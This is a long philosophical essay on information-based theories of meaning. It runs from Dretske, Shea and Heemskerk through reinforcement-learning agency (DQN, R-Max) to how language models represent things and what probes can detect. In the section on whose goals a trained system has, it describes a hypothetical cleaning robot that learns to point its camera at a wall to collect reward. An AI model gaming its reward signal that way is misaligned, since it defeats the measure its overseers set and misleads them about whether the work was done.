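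Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, claims more for the same quantity. Philosophers usually say that communication theory measures amounts of information and ignores its content. Isaac replies that Alan Turing developed equivalent mathematics while breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, where content was the whole point. Turing asked how a piece of evidence should change one's view of a hypothesis, and measured the change by the same logarithm of a ratio. Isaac collects these changes into a list, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The content of an event e is

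⟨ log P(e₁|e)/P(e₁), log P(e₂|e)/P(e₂), log P(e₃|e)/P(e₃), … ⟩

with one entry for every event that e might bear on. The list for smoke has large positive entries for fire, danger and poor visibility, and perhaps a negative one for a thunderstorm. Two events are close in meaning if their lists are similar, as the lists for dark clouds and low air pressure would be.

Isaac has some evidence that such lists are useful. In 2007 John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy compared several ways of summarizing which words occur near which others in a large body of text, and tested the results on tasks such as choosing synonyms. A version of Isaac's list with all the negative entries set to zero did best, but the unmodified list did worst. Isaac blames the unmodified list's poor result on the limited amount of text, in which many words that could occur together happen not to. He also notes that the tests measure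 the information words carry about other words, not about the world.

Mutual information is symmetrical, so Isaac has to explain why aboutness has a direction. He answers that smoke means a change in probabilities, but a change in probabilities does not mean smoke. That is true, but the entry for fire in the list for smoke equals the entry for smoke in the list for fire, so each is a sign of the other to exactly the same degree. Isaac welcomes this symmetry as a fact about nature, and says that events divide into signs and things signified only when an organism detects one and needs to respond to the other. On this view, the direction comes from the organism's use of the correlation.

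Isaac's account of error is tentative. Like Scarantino, he holds that smoke without fire is not an error, because the smoke did make fire more probable. Shannon's theory assumes that the underlying probabilities are stable, so he looks for error in cases where they shift. An event may then convey a change in the odds that no longer matches the real one. Isaac admits that nobody has worked this out. Even if someone did, it would only explain how a signal can be wrong about the odds, and a frog that snaps at a pellet seems to be wrong about the pellet.

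### Bees, colours and missing representations

Artiga and Sebastián make four objections to the theories of Eliasmith and Usher, and to Rupert's 1999 version, which uses only the comparison of triggers and restricts it to natural kinds. One objection concerns error, which these theories were meant to make possible.

The dronefly is a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that 40% of the bee-like insects a predator meets are bees and 60% are droneflies, and that each kind triggers the predator's alarm state 60% of the time. Most of the insects that trigger the state are therefore droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the state is still about bees, or about something dangerous, because otherwise nothing would explain why the predator ignores harmless food. But bees are no more likely than droneflies to trigger the state, so Usher's rule does not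 give it that content. If bees came to look slightly less typical and so triggered the state less reliably, the rule would favour droneflies.

The rule allows errors to be common. If bees triggered the state 70% of the time instead, the state would represent bees, as far as the comparison of triggers goes, even though droneflies would still cause 56% of its occurrences. But the rule excludes a mimic that triggers the state as reliably as the original does. Artiga and Sebastián also object that content should not depend on how common things are, since killing some bees should not change what an animal's state means. This objection counts against average mutual information, but less against Usher's comparison of triggers, because killing some bees does not change how likely each remaining bee is to trigger the state.

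Another objection is that these theories allow a brain state only one content. Different mixtures of wavelengths can have the same effect on the three kinds of colour receptor in the human eye, and so look identical. The resulting brain state should be about both. But if one mixture triggers it slightly more often, the other drops out of its content, even if it is the second most common colour in the surroundings. Comparing states creates a similar problem when a brain keeps more than one record of the same thing. A ball rolling behind a screen may produce one state in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex, both tracking its path, but Usher's rule lets only the more reliable one represent the path.

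Rupert suggested accepting several contents when their success rates are roughly equal and well above the rest. This helps with the colours, but it also makes the predator's state ambiguous between "bee" and "dronefly", so its mistakes about droneflies no longer count as mistakes. The probabilities look the same whether a state has two meanings or one meaning and a persistent error.

Artiga and Sebastián's most general objection is that a rule for choosing between contents does not explain why a state has any content. Anything with causes and effects carries information about them. If a rule assigns content to whatever correlates best with a given thing, it will assign content to puddles and tree stumps as readily as to brain states, so it works only on states that someone has already identified as representations.

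### Why the nearest thing wins

The remaining objection concerns distance, and here the trouble is mathematical. Suppose that an object is present half the time and that a stimulus, such as a pattern of light on the retina, matches the object on 90% of occasions. An inner state then matches the stimulus on 90% of occasions, and the errors at the two links are symmetrical and independent. The inner state agrees with the object when both links work or both fail, which happens with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Writing O for the object, S for the stimulus and R for the inner state,

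I(R;S) = 1 − H(0.10) = 0.53 bits

I(R;O) = 1 − H(0.18) = 0.32 bits.

A rule that picks the best-correlated item implies that the state is about the light on the retina. Usher's inequalities give the same result, since the light turns the state on 90% of the time and the object does so 82% of the time.

Other error rates would not help. A theorem called the *data-processing inequality* states that if O affects R only by way of S, then

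I(R;O) ≤ I(R;S).

No later stage in a chain can recover information about the source that an earlier stage has lost. To prove the inequality, one splits up the information that R shares with O and S together in two ways:

I(R;S) + I(R;O|S) = I(R;O) + I(R;S|O).

The term I(R;O|S) is the information that the object adds about the state once one knows the stimulus. It is zero because the state has no contact with the object except through the stimulus. Mutual information is never negative, so I(R;S) must be at least as large as I(R;O). The difference between them is I(R;S|O), which is 0.21 bits in the example. It measures how much the state follows the stimulus when the object stays the same, including when the pattern appears without the object. If the stimulus always matched the presence of the object, I(R;S) and I(R;O) would be equal.

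The same argument can then be applied to causes inside the brain. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Its activity will normally correlate better with earlier activity in the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, than with faces. A theory that implies the region represents the thalamus contains a mistake.

Eliasmith anticipated this problem and added that a state's content cannot be anything that an internal computation connects to that state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations as operations on representations, so applying this condition would require already knowing which states represent what. The condition would also still allow patterns of light to count as contents, and it would rule out cases in which brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

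Dretske's idea of several routes to one object does better, though it also falls short. Suppose that sight, sound and smell each match the presence of an object 90% of the time, with independent errors, and that the inner state follows the majority. The state then matches the object 97.2% of the time and each single cue 91% of the time, so it carries 0.82 bits about the object and only 0.56 about any one cue. But it carries a full bit about whether at least two of the three cues are on. By the data processing inequality, some condition defined on the three cues together will always do at least as well as the object, because the object affects the state only through those cues. A majority of cues may seem too artificial for an animal to represent, but mutual information gives no reason to exclude it.

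### What use adds

What the state does provides a reason. Suppose that the inner state makes a frog strike with its tongue, and that the object is a fly. A strike is worth +1 if there is a fly and −1 if there isn't. Even with the stimulus held fixed, the result depends on whether there is a fly, but once the fly is held fixed, the pattern on the retina makes no further difference. The state therefore depends only on the stimulus, while the frog's success depends only on the fly. A measure of correlation between state and world captures only the first of these dependences.

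Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, builds a theory that uses both halves. He starts from a very permissive notion of correlation. An item a's being in state F carries *exploitable correlational information* about b's being in state G if and only if there are regions D and D′ such that, when a is in D and b is in D′, one of these holds for a single underlying reason:

- P(b is G | a is F) > P(b is G)
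- P(b is G | a is F) < P(b is G)

The requirement of a single reason matters because animals apply what they have learned to new cases. Suppose a shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and by coincidence the same shade on leaves is a sign of a plant toxin. Someone who fell ill from the meat and now avoids the leaves is right by luck. For Scarantino, a coincidence can carry information, since anyone who knows that all the coins in a man's pocket are silver can tell that a coin is silver by seeing it come out of the pocket. Shea wants correlations that explain why an animal's behaviour keeps succeeding, which a coincidence cannot do.

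He then defines the behaviour to explain, which he calls a *task function*. This is an outcome that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that some process has stabilized. That process may be natural selection, learning, the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design. Catching flies is a task function of the frog's tongue strike. *Unmediated explanatory information* is exploitable correlational information, carried by a system's internal components, that directly helps explain how the system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm. A component that carries such information about a condition represents that condition.

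The word "unmediated" addresses the problem of distance. One could explain the frog's success by saying that the cells in its retina correlate with small dark moving shapes, but the explanation would be incomplete without adding that such shapes are usually flies. An explanation that mentions the correlation between the cells and flies needs no such addition, so the cells represent a fly. Shea allows that the cells may well correlate more tightly with the pattern on the retina, but on his theory a stronger correlation does not take priority over a weaker one. The weaker one only has to be strong enough to explain how the behaviour became established. A very weak correlation can be enough where a predator may eat an animal that misses a warning.

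This also settles which region to measure a correlation in, a question Millikan had raised against an earlier version of Shea's theory. She argued that the magnetic bacteria lie within any number of regions, and that north is a good guide to oxygen-free water in some and a bad one in others. Shea now uses the region in which the behaviour became established, much as Dretske relied on an animal's natural habitat.

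Three of the four objections are much weaker against a theory like this. The predator's state can be about bees even if most of the insects that trigger it are droneflies, because avoiding stings explains why the avoidance persists. The visual and auditory cortex can both represent the path of the ball, since Shea allows more than one state to have the same content. A puddle represents nothing, because it performs no task by processing internal states.

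The objection about distance has had the most influence on the theory's form, but answering it raises doubts about the role of information. Artiga and Sebastián suspect that once a function determines how far away the content lies, information may no longer play an important role. That seems too strong, because if the cells in the frog's retina did not correlate with flies, its strikes would miss and no function would have formed. The correlation is needed to explain the frog's success, but its size does not determine the content.

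Functions also leave some questions open. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot favour catching flies over catching small dark things if the two always went together in the frog's past. Shea replies that frogs were not nourished by the smallness or darkness of what they ate, so only being a fly explains why the behaviour survived. He cannot separate "fly" from "flying nutritious object" in the same way, since both explain its survival equally well. He accepts this vagueness and thinks English words are more specific than any representation in a frog.

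He is less accommodating towards theories on which an animal's state is about whatever best explains the pattern in its sensory input. He imagines a frog that lays its eggs in small pools, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants, and the plants explain why those sights and smells go together. But the eggs would do just as well in a pool somewhere else, so the frog's state is about water.

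Karen Neander, who also explains content by function, ties content more closely to the senses. She notes that scientists who study how toads hunt want to know how a toad picks out its prey, and she holds that a state represents only what the animal can discriminate. A toad cannot tell a fly from a small dark pellet, so on her view it makes no error when it snaps at the pellet. Shea answers that the scientists are asking how the toad represents prey, not what it represents, and that Neander's contents cannot explain why things go badly for a toad that moves to a place full of pellets. Shea's contents better explain why a behaviour succeeds or fails, while Neander's stay closer to the mechanism that produces it, so the choice between them depends on what one wants content to explain.

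### Mutual information in the laboratory

Randy Gallistel, a neuroscientist, urged Shea to replace his permissive notion of correlation with mutual information, which measures exactly how strong a connection is. Shea declined, saying that he did not need anything stronger. Heemskerk (2024) sides with Gallistel in a doctoral thesis, *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, and argues that neuroscientists already rely on a theory of content that nobody has written down, which Heemskerk calls maxMI, for maximal mutual information. On this theory, an item is the content of a representation R if and only if R shares mutual information with every member of a set of candidate items, and shares more with that item than with any of the others.

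Three restrictions keep this from being Eliasmith's rule over again:

- The values of R must be ones that later stages of processing can use.
- The values of each candidate must be ones that the senses can tell apart.
- The function of the system that contains R must determine which candidates belong to the set.

Heemskerk uses "function" in a different sense from Shea, following Cummins, for whom a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, whatever its history. A newly formed duplicate of a person could therefore have states with content immediately, since it would have the same capacities as the person.

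The thesis illustrates the rule with an imaginary face-recognition neuron that is on a tenth of the time. The neuron shares 1.147 bits with the distance between the eyes, 0.230 bits with the distance between the ears and 0.451 bits with the width of the mouth, so of these candidates it represents the distance between the eyes. The figures only illustrate the procedure, because a neuron that is on a tenth of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits and cannot share 1.147 bits with anything.

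Another argument draws on research practice. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often show an animal many random images and average the ones that made the neuron fire. Under certain assumptions, including that the random values follow a bell curve, this average identifies the feature that has the most mutual information with the neuron's firing. When the values don't follow a bell curve, researchers treat the resulting deviations as errors to correct, or switch to a method that searches directly for the features with the most mutual information. Heemskerk concludes that researchers take the feature with the most mutual information to be the content, even when they never mention that maximum.

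These methods show that researchers look for the strongest connection among the features they are testing. They are weaker evidence about distance, because researchers compare one feature of an image with another and do not usually include the animal's own retina among the candidates. If they did, the data-processing inequality implies that no feature of the image could score higher than the retina. So the restriction on candidates has to exclude the retina, as the unmediated explanation does for Shea. If the capacity in question is recognizing faces, the candidates are features of faces, and mutual information can then be used to choose between eyes and mouths. In the chain with 10% error at each link, the function would have to exclude the stimulus before the comparison, because the stimulus has 0.53 bits of mutual information and the more distant cause has only 0.32.

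Heemskerk is not much troubled by contents that lie closer to the senses than Shea would like. Shea wants to explain why a representation became established, whereas neuroscientists want to explain how a brain recognizes a face. For that purpose, a particular combination of measurements may be a better content than "my aunt". Neander stays close to the mechanism for a similar reason, though she does not use mutual information to choose the content.

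The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that contents belong in such explanations. She thinks they are often a gloss, which makes a theory easier to follow without being part of it. Heemskerk (2025), in the thesis *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content against her, but only for studies in which a change in content would affect later stages of processing. Heemskerk allows that Egan may be right about much of cognitive science.

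## Can an artefact mean anything? From Dretske's denial to reinforcement learning

In Dretske's theory, an internal state that indicates something acquires meaning when learning gives it control of a movement because of what it indicates. The theory does not require the system to be alive. Yet Dretske argued several times between 1985 and 1993 that computers do not think, and in 1993 he concluded that genuine intelligence cannot be artificial.

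### Symbols that matter to someone else

In *Machines and the mental*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Dretske (1985) compared himself with the most sophisticated computers of the time. He admitted that he lacked specialized skills and knowledge, but thought he had everything a rational agent needs. He argued that computers do lack something essential, because they have no access to the meaning of the symbols they manipulate. For example, a payroll program would run the same way if its numbers stood for sheep instead of pay.

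In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denied that computers even do arithmetic. He distinguished what people do with an instrument from what the instrument does. When someone adds up a bill on a calculator, the person does the adding, while the calculator moves electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. He argued that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

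Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, objected that Dretske's talk of "access" conflated a state meaning something to a system with the system being able to tell what the state means. The first can hold without the second, and Dretske's later theory needs only the first. The rat presumably cannot reflect on its own states, but its state C still means that the light is on, and what matters is that this meaning helps to explain what the rat does.

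In his 1985 address, Dretske had already sketched how it could. A beam balance tips because a bowling ball is heavier than a basketball, and he took this to show that something as abstract as a difference in weight can be a cause. He thought a correlation could also be a cause. Someone who has often found a visitor at the door when the bell rang comes to respond differently to the sound, because exposure to the correlation changes which nerve cells the sound activates.

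In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, Beckermann pointed out that the same explanation fits a dog, although Dretske had just denied that a trained police dog responds to what its internal states mean. Beckermann imagines a dog called Hasso who learns that there is food in the kitchen when a bell rings. If the door is shut, Hasso may jump out of a window and come back in through the garden. If he isn't hungry, he stays on the sofa. This suggests that he has learned to connect the bell with food in the kitchen rather than with one fixed movement. If his owner starts using the bell to announce rain instead, Hasso will still run to the kitchen, so his behaviour depends on the connection he has learned and not on what the bell now means.

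Beckermann concluded that a machine could in principle understand symbols. It would need senses that normally put it in a certain internal state when, and only when, some condition holds, and it would have to learn to enter that state when it perceives a symbol. By 1988 Dretske's own theory allowed a trained animal's internal states to have meaning, and it is hard to see how the theory could exclude such a machine.

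### The Chinese room and the compass

Dennett notes that in 1985 Dretske cited with approval John Searle's attack on artificial intelligence. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle understands none of them. He concluded that running a program, which also consists of following rules about shapes, is not enough for understanding.

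*Robot Intentionality III*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, contrasts Dretske's response to Searle's Chinese room with those of two of Searle's critics, Margaret Boden and Ned Block. Boden replied that the room does contain some intentionality, however rudimentary, and Block that the man in it could, without being aware of it, be running a system that understands Chinese. Dretske granted Searle's point and asked what one would have to add to the rules to make the symbols about something.

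Dretske explained this approach in his essay "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works". To understand a mind, he thought, one must know how to build it from parts that do not have minds. A recipe for candy cannot list candy as an ingredient, even candy that someone else made. Likewise, a recipe for thought cannot include the interpretations people give to a machine's symbols. Dretske and Searle agree up to this point.

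Dretske thought that a compass from a hardware store could supply a suitable ingredient for meaning. A compass indicates magnetic north whether or not anyone reads it. It does not indicate where polar bears live, even though they live in the far north, because its needle would point the same way if they all moved south. Beliefs are selective in a similar way, because someone can believe that a needle points north without believing that it points towards polar bears.

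Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* turns this into an argument with two premises. Some descriptions can go from true to false when one expression is replaced with another for the same thing. The first premise is that if ascribing a property to something produces such a description, the thing has *original intentionality*, which it does not owe to any interpreter. The second is that saying what a compass indicates produces such a description. It follows that a compass has original intentionality.

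The first premise seems to have exceptions, a possibility raised in the notes. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, and seven is the number of days in a week. But nine is not necessarily greater than the number of days in a week, because people could have settled on a week of ten days. The number nine is not about anything, so a description can have this feature even when the thing described has no intentionality. The argument may still give Dretske the ingredient he needed, a feature of thought that occurs outside minds. A compass also falls short of thought in another way, because it can be wrong only if it has a function, and a shop-bought compass gets its function from people.

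Searle argued that a computer's symbols and rules are a way of describing a physical process, and that nothing is a computer unless someone treats it as one. Dretske could accept this, because the needle depends on the magnetic field whether or not anyone describes it in terms of symbols. Searle also considered giving the system a camera and a robot body, but argued that the camera's signals would only be more shapes for the man to look up. The man would indeed learn nothing from them, but on Dretske's theory a state gets its meaning from how it gained control of behaviour, so nobody inside the system has to be able to read it.

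### What is built in was not learned

A camera would not have been enough for Dretske either, since a thermostat has a sensor but an engineer decides what the sensor controls. *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio* summarises his argument in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (Dretske, 1993). According to that summary, philosophers think of intelligence like money, which everyone has in some amount, while computer scientists think of it like wealth, which only people with more than the average amount have. A machine could outperform most people at some task and still have no intelligence in the philosophers' sense. Dretske also still required that thoughts explain what the thinker does.

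Butlin reports that Dretske thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial is a product of learning. The second premise is weak, because people can build a machine that then learns. Butlin finds the claim surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in connectionist systems (networks of simple linked units) in *Explaining Behavior*. Perhaps Dretske meant that what an engineer installs is not intelligence and that what a machine goes on to learn is not artificial. That would fit the rest of his theory, but it would not rule out intelligent machines.

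Dretske had taken roughly this position in a letter that Dennett quotes. Dennett had imagined someone who builds a giant robot to carry their hibernating body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and compete or cooperate with other robots, all without help. Dretske answered that the functions its engineers planned would be merely assigned, however well they had foreseen its surroundings, but that its internal states could acquire functions of their own through learning in its first days or years of service. He thought it possible to create "an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it from the moment it was made.

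*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests that engineers could build in advance most of what a machine needs to represent things. A machine may acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it already has may come to represent something. If engineers know what surroundings the machine will meet, they can install states "destined" to become representations once it interacts with those surroundings. The lightning-made copy of the learning bird was similar, because its weight was accidental at first but soon came to depend mostly on the copy's own experience. On this view, Dretske's requirement might delay a designed mind only briefly, although the mind's behaviour would hardly change when its states began to mean something.

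### A network that learned to label pandas

Machines that learn give a more direct test of the 1993 claim. Butlin applies the three conditions he draws from Dretske to AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections with adjustable weights. In training, AlexNet received an image, assigned a probability to each category and then received the correct label. Backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce the error. Over many images, this made the network more likely to give the correct label the highest probability.

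Butlin argues that AlexNet meets all three conditions. Some pattern of activity in the trained network correlates with images of pandas. The network has learned to assign a high probability to "panda" when that pattern occurs. It learned this partly because of the correlation, since training tends to preserve weights that link the pattern to the right label.

He takes this to show that the conditions are too weak. AlexNet has the function of classifying images but pursues no goal, just as a heart has a function without being an agent. But his objection is about agency, whereas Dretske used much the same conditions to explain meaning. One could accept that the pattern represents something and still deny that AlexNet acts.

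It is less clear what the pattern represents. The network has only received images, so "picture of a panda" explains its training at least as well as "panda" does. People also supplied the labels, which recalls Fodor's worry that a learner's states would mean whatever its teacher intended to reward. But AlexNet's weights depend on the labels people gave, whatever they intended. If they had carelessly labelled red pandas as pandas, the pattern would probably have responded to pictures of both animals.

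### Acting for later effects

Butlin solves this by asking what the learning process is sensitive to. AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input and the outputs have no effect on later inputs. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives a numerical reward after each output, and its outputs affect its later inputs. Its task is to maximise total reward, so it may have to give up a small reward now to reach a situation where larger ones are available.

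His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level in 2015. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were a player's possible moves, and its reward was the change in the score. DQN estimated a quantity written Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. Nobody gave it the true value. After each action it adjusted its estimate using the *temporal-difference error*:

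R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means the action turned out better than the old estimate implied, so the estimate goes up.

In Butlin's example, a system in situation s₁ can choose between actions a₂ and a₃. Action a₂ leads to s₂, and from there a₄ leads to s₄, where there is a high reward. Suppose that this reward is 10 and that a₂ itself brings nothing, while a₃ brings a reward of 2 and nothing afterwards. Let γ be 0.9, and let each update add half of the error to the old estimate. (The numbers are invented.) The estimates then develop as follows when the system takes the longer route three times:

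| | Estimate for a₂ in s₁ | Estimate for a₄ in s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After one run | 0 | 5 |
| After two runs | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After three runs | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, a₂ brings no reward and leads to a situation with an estimate of 0, so its estimate stays at 0. Then a₄ brings a reward of 10, which raises its estimate to 5. On the second run, a₂ again brings no reward, but it now leads to a situation with an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the estimate for a₂ to 2.25. This is more than the 2 that a₃ is worth, so the system will choose a₂ when it picks the action with the highest estimate. Over many runs, the estimates for a₂ and a₄ approach 9 and 10.

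The learning bird in the earlier model followed the rule w ← w + 0.1(r − w), which is the same kind of update with γ set to 0. With γ = 0, the estimate for a₂ would stay at 0 no matter how often the system took the longer route. The term γQ(s′, a′) passes credit for a reward back to the actions that led to it.

Butlin uses this difference to define agency. An agent, he says, responds differently to different inputs, at least some of the time, because it has gone through a process that involves learning. This process must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence it, and its function must be to promote a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes. AlexNet fails this second condition. A robot that an engineer has programmed to run efficiently through one particular maze is not an agent either, because it has not learned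 anything.

Butlin also denies agency to most systems that solve "bandit" problems, in which they must discover which of several options gives the most reward, because their choices do not change the situation they face. By this standard the bird in the model is not an agent either, although a real bird's pecks do affect what it encounters next. But the model bird's state A gained control of pecking because it indicated food, which is all that Dretske's theory of meaning requires. Sensitivity to later effects therefore seems to be necessary for action but not for content.

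Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough. Butlin counts such a frozen system as an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Dretske has to say something similar about a rat that presses a bar out of habit. Butlin also considers a network that engineers train by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner. This network would behave the same way and meet Dretske's conditions, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because the later effects of its actions explain only where its training examples came from.

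This distinction is hard to maintain because software can be copied. Engineers can duplicate DQN by copying its weights, and the duplicate has had no training of its own. If the duplicate counts as an agent because learning produced the original weights, then the imitator has some claim to be one too, since its weights also depend on that learning. If the duplicate does not count, then many trained systems are not agents, because they run on copied weights.

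### Looking ahead

DQN learns from a reward after receiving it, while other reinforcement learners use what they have learned to look ahead. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the situations each action leads to and another of the expected reward in each situation. To choose an action, it compares the possible sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps and picks the first action of the best sequence. In s₁, such a system could calculate that a₂ followed by a₄ is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while a₃ is worth 2.

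The two methods respond differently when the surroundings change. If the reward in s₄ disappears after the three runs in the table, the first system's estimate for a₂ goes *up* on the next run, from 4.5 to 6.19, because a₂ leads to a situation whose estimate is still high. That system needs five unrewarded runs before a₂ looks worse than a₃. A system that looks ahead can change its choice as soon as it corrects the table entry for s₄.

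Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search forward in a model of their environment have a form of agency that one can reasonably call acting for reasons. On his earlier account, search alone would not be enough. He excluded planning systems that get their model from a programmer, because they plan without learning.

*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* distinguishes the reason why something happened from the reason for which someone acted, which makes the claim harder to establish. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping is a reason why you missed it, but you did not miss it *for* that reason. If you go to the doctor because you keep oversleeping, you are acting for that reason. The question is whether robots can act on considerations that they take to favour what they do.

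A system that looks ahead comes closer to this than DQN does. The reward in s₄ explains why both systems choose a₂, but only the one that looks ahead chooses it by working out that a₂ leads to s₄. Whether this counts as *taking* the reward to favour a₂ depends on how much "taking" requires. Dretske's standard is lower. For him, an animal acts for a reason if what its internal states indicated explains why they control its behaviour, and DQN might meet that standard without looking ahead. Acting for reasons would still leave open whether a reinforcement learner can deserve praise or blame, which Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* treats as a separate question.

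### Whose goals are they?

One could object that DQN's functions are borrowed, like those of a fuel gauge, because engineers chose its reward. Dennett's example of a borrowed function is a drinks machine in the United States that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Its owners then send it to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and material as American quarters. If they chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the state now registers quarter-balboas, and an American quarter triggers it by mistake. The machine's internal workings are the same, and only its owners' purposes have changed.

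Functions that arise in training may follow people's purposes less closely. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to keep a floor clean and rewards it whenever its camera shows no dirt. The robot might learn to point the camera at a wall. An internal state that indicates where the wall is would then control the camera because of what it indicates, although the engineer did not intend this. By Dretske's standard, the state would have acquired its function through the robot's own learning.

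The engineer chose the reward, but this does not obviously mean that the robot's states get their content from the engineer. Breeders chose sheepdogs for their eagerness to herd, yet a dog's belief about where the sheep are does not get its content from the breeders. Dennett goes further and compares people to a robot built to keep a hibernating person safe until 2401. He argues that our own intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes.

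Natural selection, however, has no intentions, and this matters to a naturalist who wants to explain how minds first arose. DQN cannot show how that happened, because its training depended on people who already had minds. But this dependence does not show that DQN's states lack content now.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system has goals depends on a choice of reference frame. One can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C as having that goal, and many different rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. A defender of a historical account like Butlin's can reply that there is a fact about which rewards a system received in training.

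History is less helpful with another part of the paper's argument, that the boundary between a system and its environment can be drawn in several places. DQN's reward comes from outside if the boundary encloses only the network, but from inside if it also encloses the program that reads the score, much as a rat's brain produces the signal that makes food rewarding. The objection that a machine's goals come from outside therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary.

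Dretske defines desire as a tendency to learn whatever movements bring a certain result. DQN had such a tendency during training, so by this definition it wanted points. A rat without food will die, whereas nothing comparable happens to DQN when it loses a game. But Dretske's definition does not mention survival, so anyone who denies that DQN wanted points for this reason is adding a condition to his theory.

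## Language models and the correlation test, 2023 to 2026

A language model learns at first from text alone, whereas the game-playing network DQN learned from pixels and a score. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. One can measure the error in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit.

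The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer transforms in turn. Activations change with the input text, while the weights stay fixed after training. A pattern of activation is therefore the natural candidate for an internal state in Dretske's sense, and training determines how much it influences the output.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, recounts a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and apparently no way of connecting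 the signal "coconut" with them. Bender and Koller thought a model trained only on text was in the same position.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a network's activations can be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them. They argue that such a state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and that a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Their account has the same elements as Dretske's 1988 theory but is more lenient, because selection can take the form of evolution, learning or training. They add that a model could meet both conditions without having a mind or understanding anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that the relevant question is how representations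 connect with things in the world, rather than with other representations or with the senses.

### Information, use and error

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out conditions that leave history aside. An internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if

- R carries information about z, which means that I(R; z) > 0,
- S can exploit that information,
- exploiting it enables S to behave robustly where z is concerned, despite small changes in circumstances, and
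- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman holds that meeting all four conditions is enough for representation, but leaves open whether every representation must meet them. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Drivers use the map to navigate the streets, not to learn about the ink, so it represents only the streets.

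Requiring mutual information above zero excludes very little, and in a large network a small test can make unrelated things look connected. Suppose a researcher tests a network on ten cities, five coastal and five inland, and each of its 10,000 units is on or off at random for each city. Each unit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on for exactly the coastal cities, so about ten units will match by chance, and in this sample each of them shares 1 bit with being on the coast. Testing on new cities would show that these matches were chance. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as models get larger.

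Yetman compares these conditions with three that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023. Harding requires that a pattern of activation carry information about a property, that the system use that information to perform a task, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman drops the last requirement. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them. Yetman concludes that accuracy or inaccuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure.

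That seems right, but calling a map inaccurate already assumes that it represents the streets as being a certain way, so dropping the requirement does not solve the problem of error. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the possibility of error as a test that any theory of content must pass, rather than as something that determines what a state is about.

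Chalmers finds two other principles in most theories. The information principle is that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be the conditions of training. The use principle is that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it causes. He thinks the information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while the use principle suits abstract concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate. Many theories now combine the two. Dretske combined them by requiring the information a state carries to explain how it is used.

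### What a probe can find

To find out what information a network's activations carry, researchers often train a second, smaller network called a *probe*. Yetman's example is a model that translates between English and French. The probe learns to predict from one layer's activations whether the original input was in English or French. If its error becomes low enough, the activations must carry information about the language.

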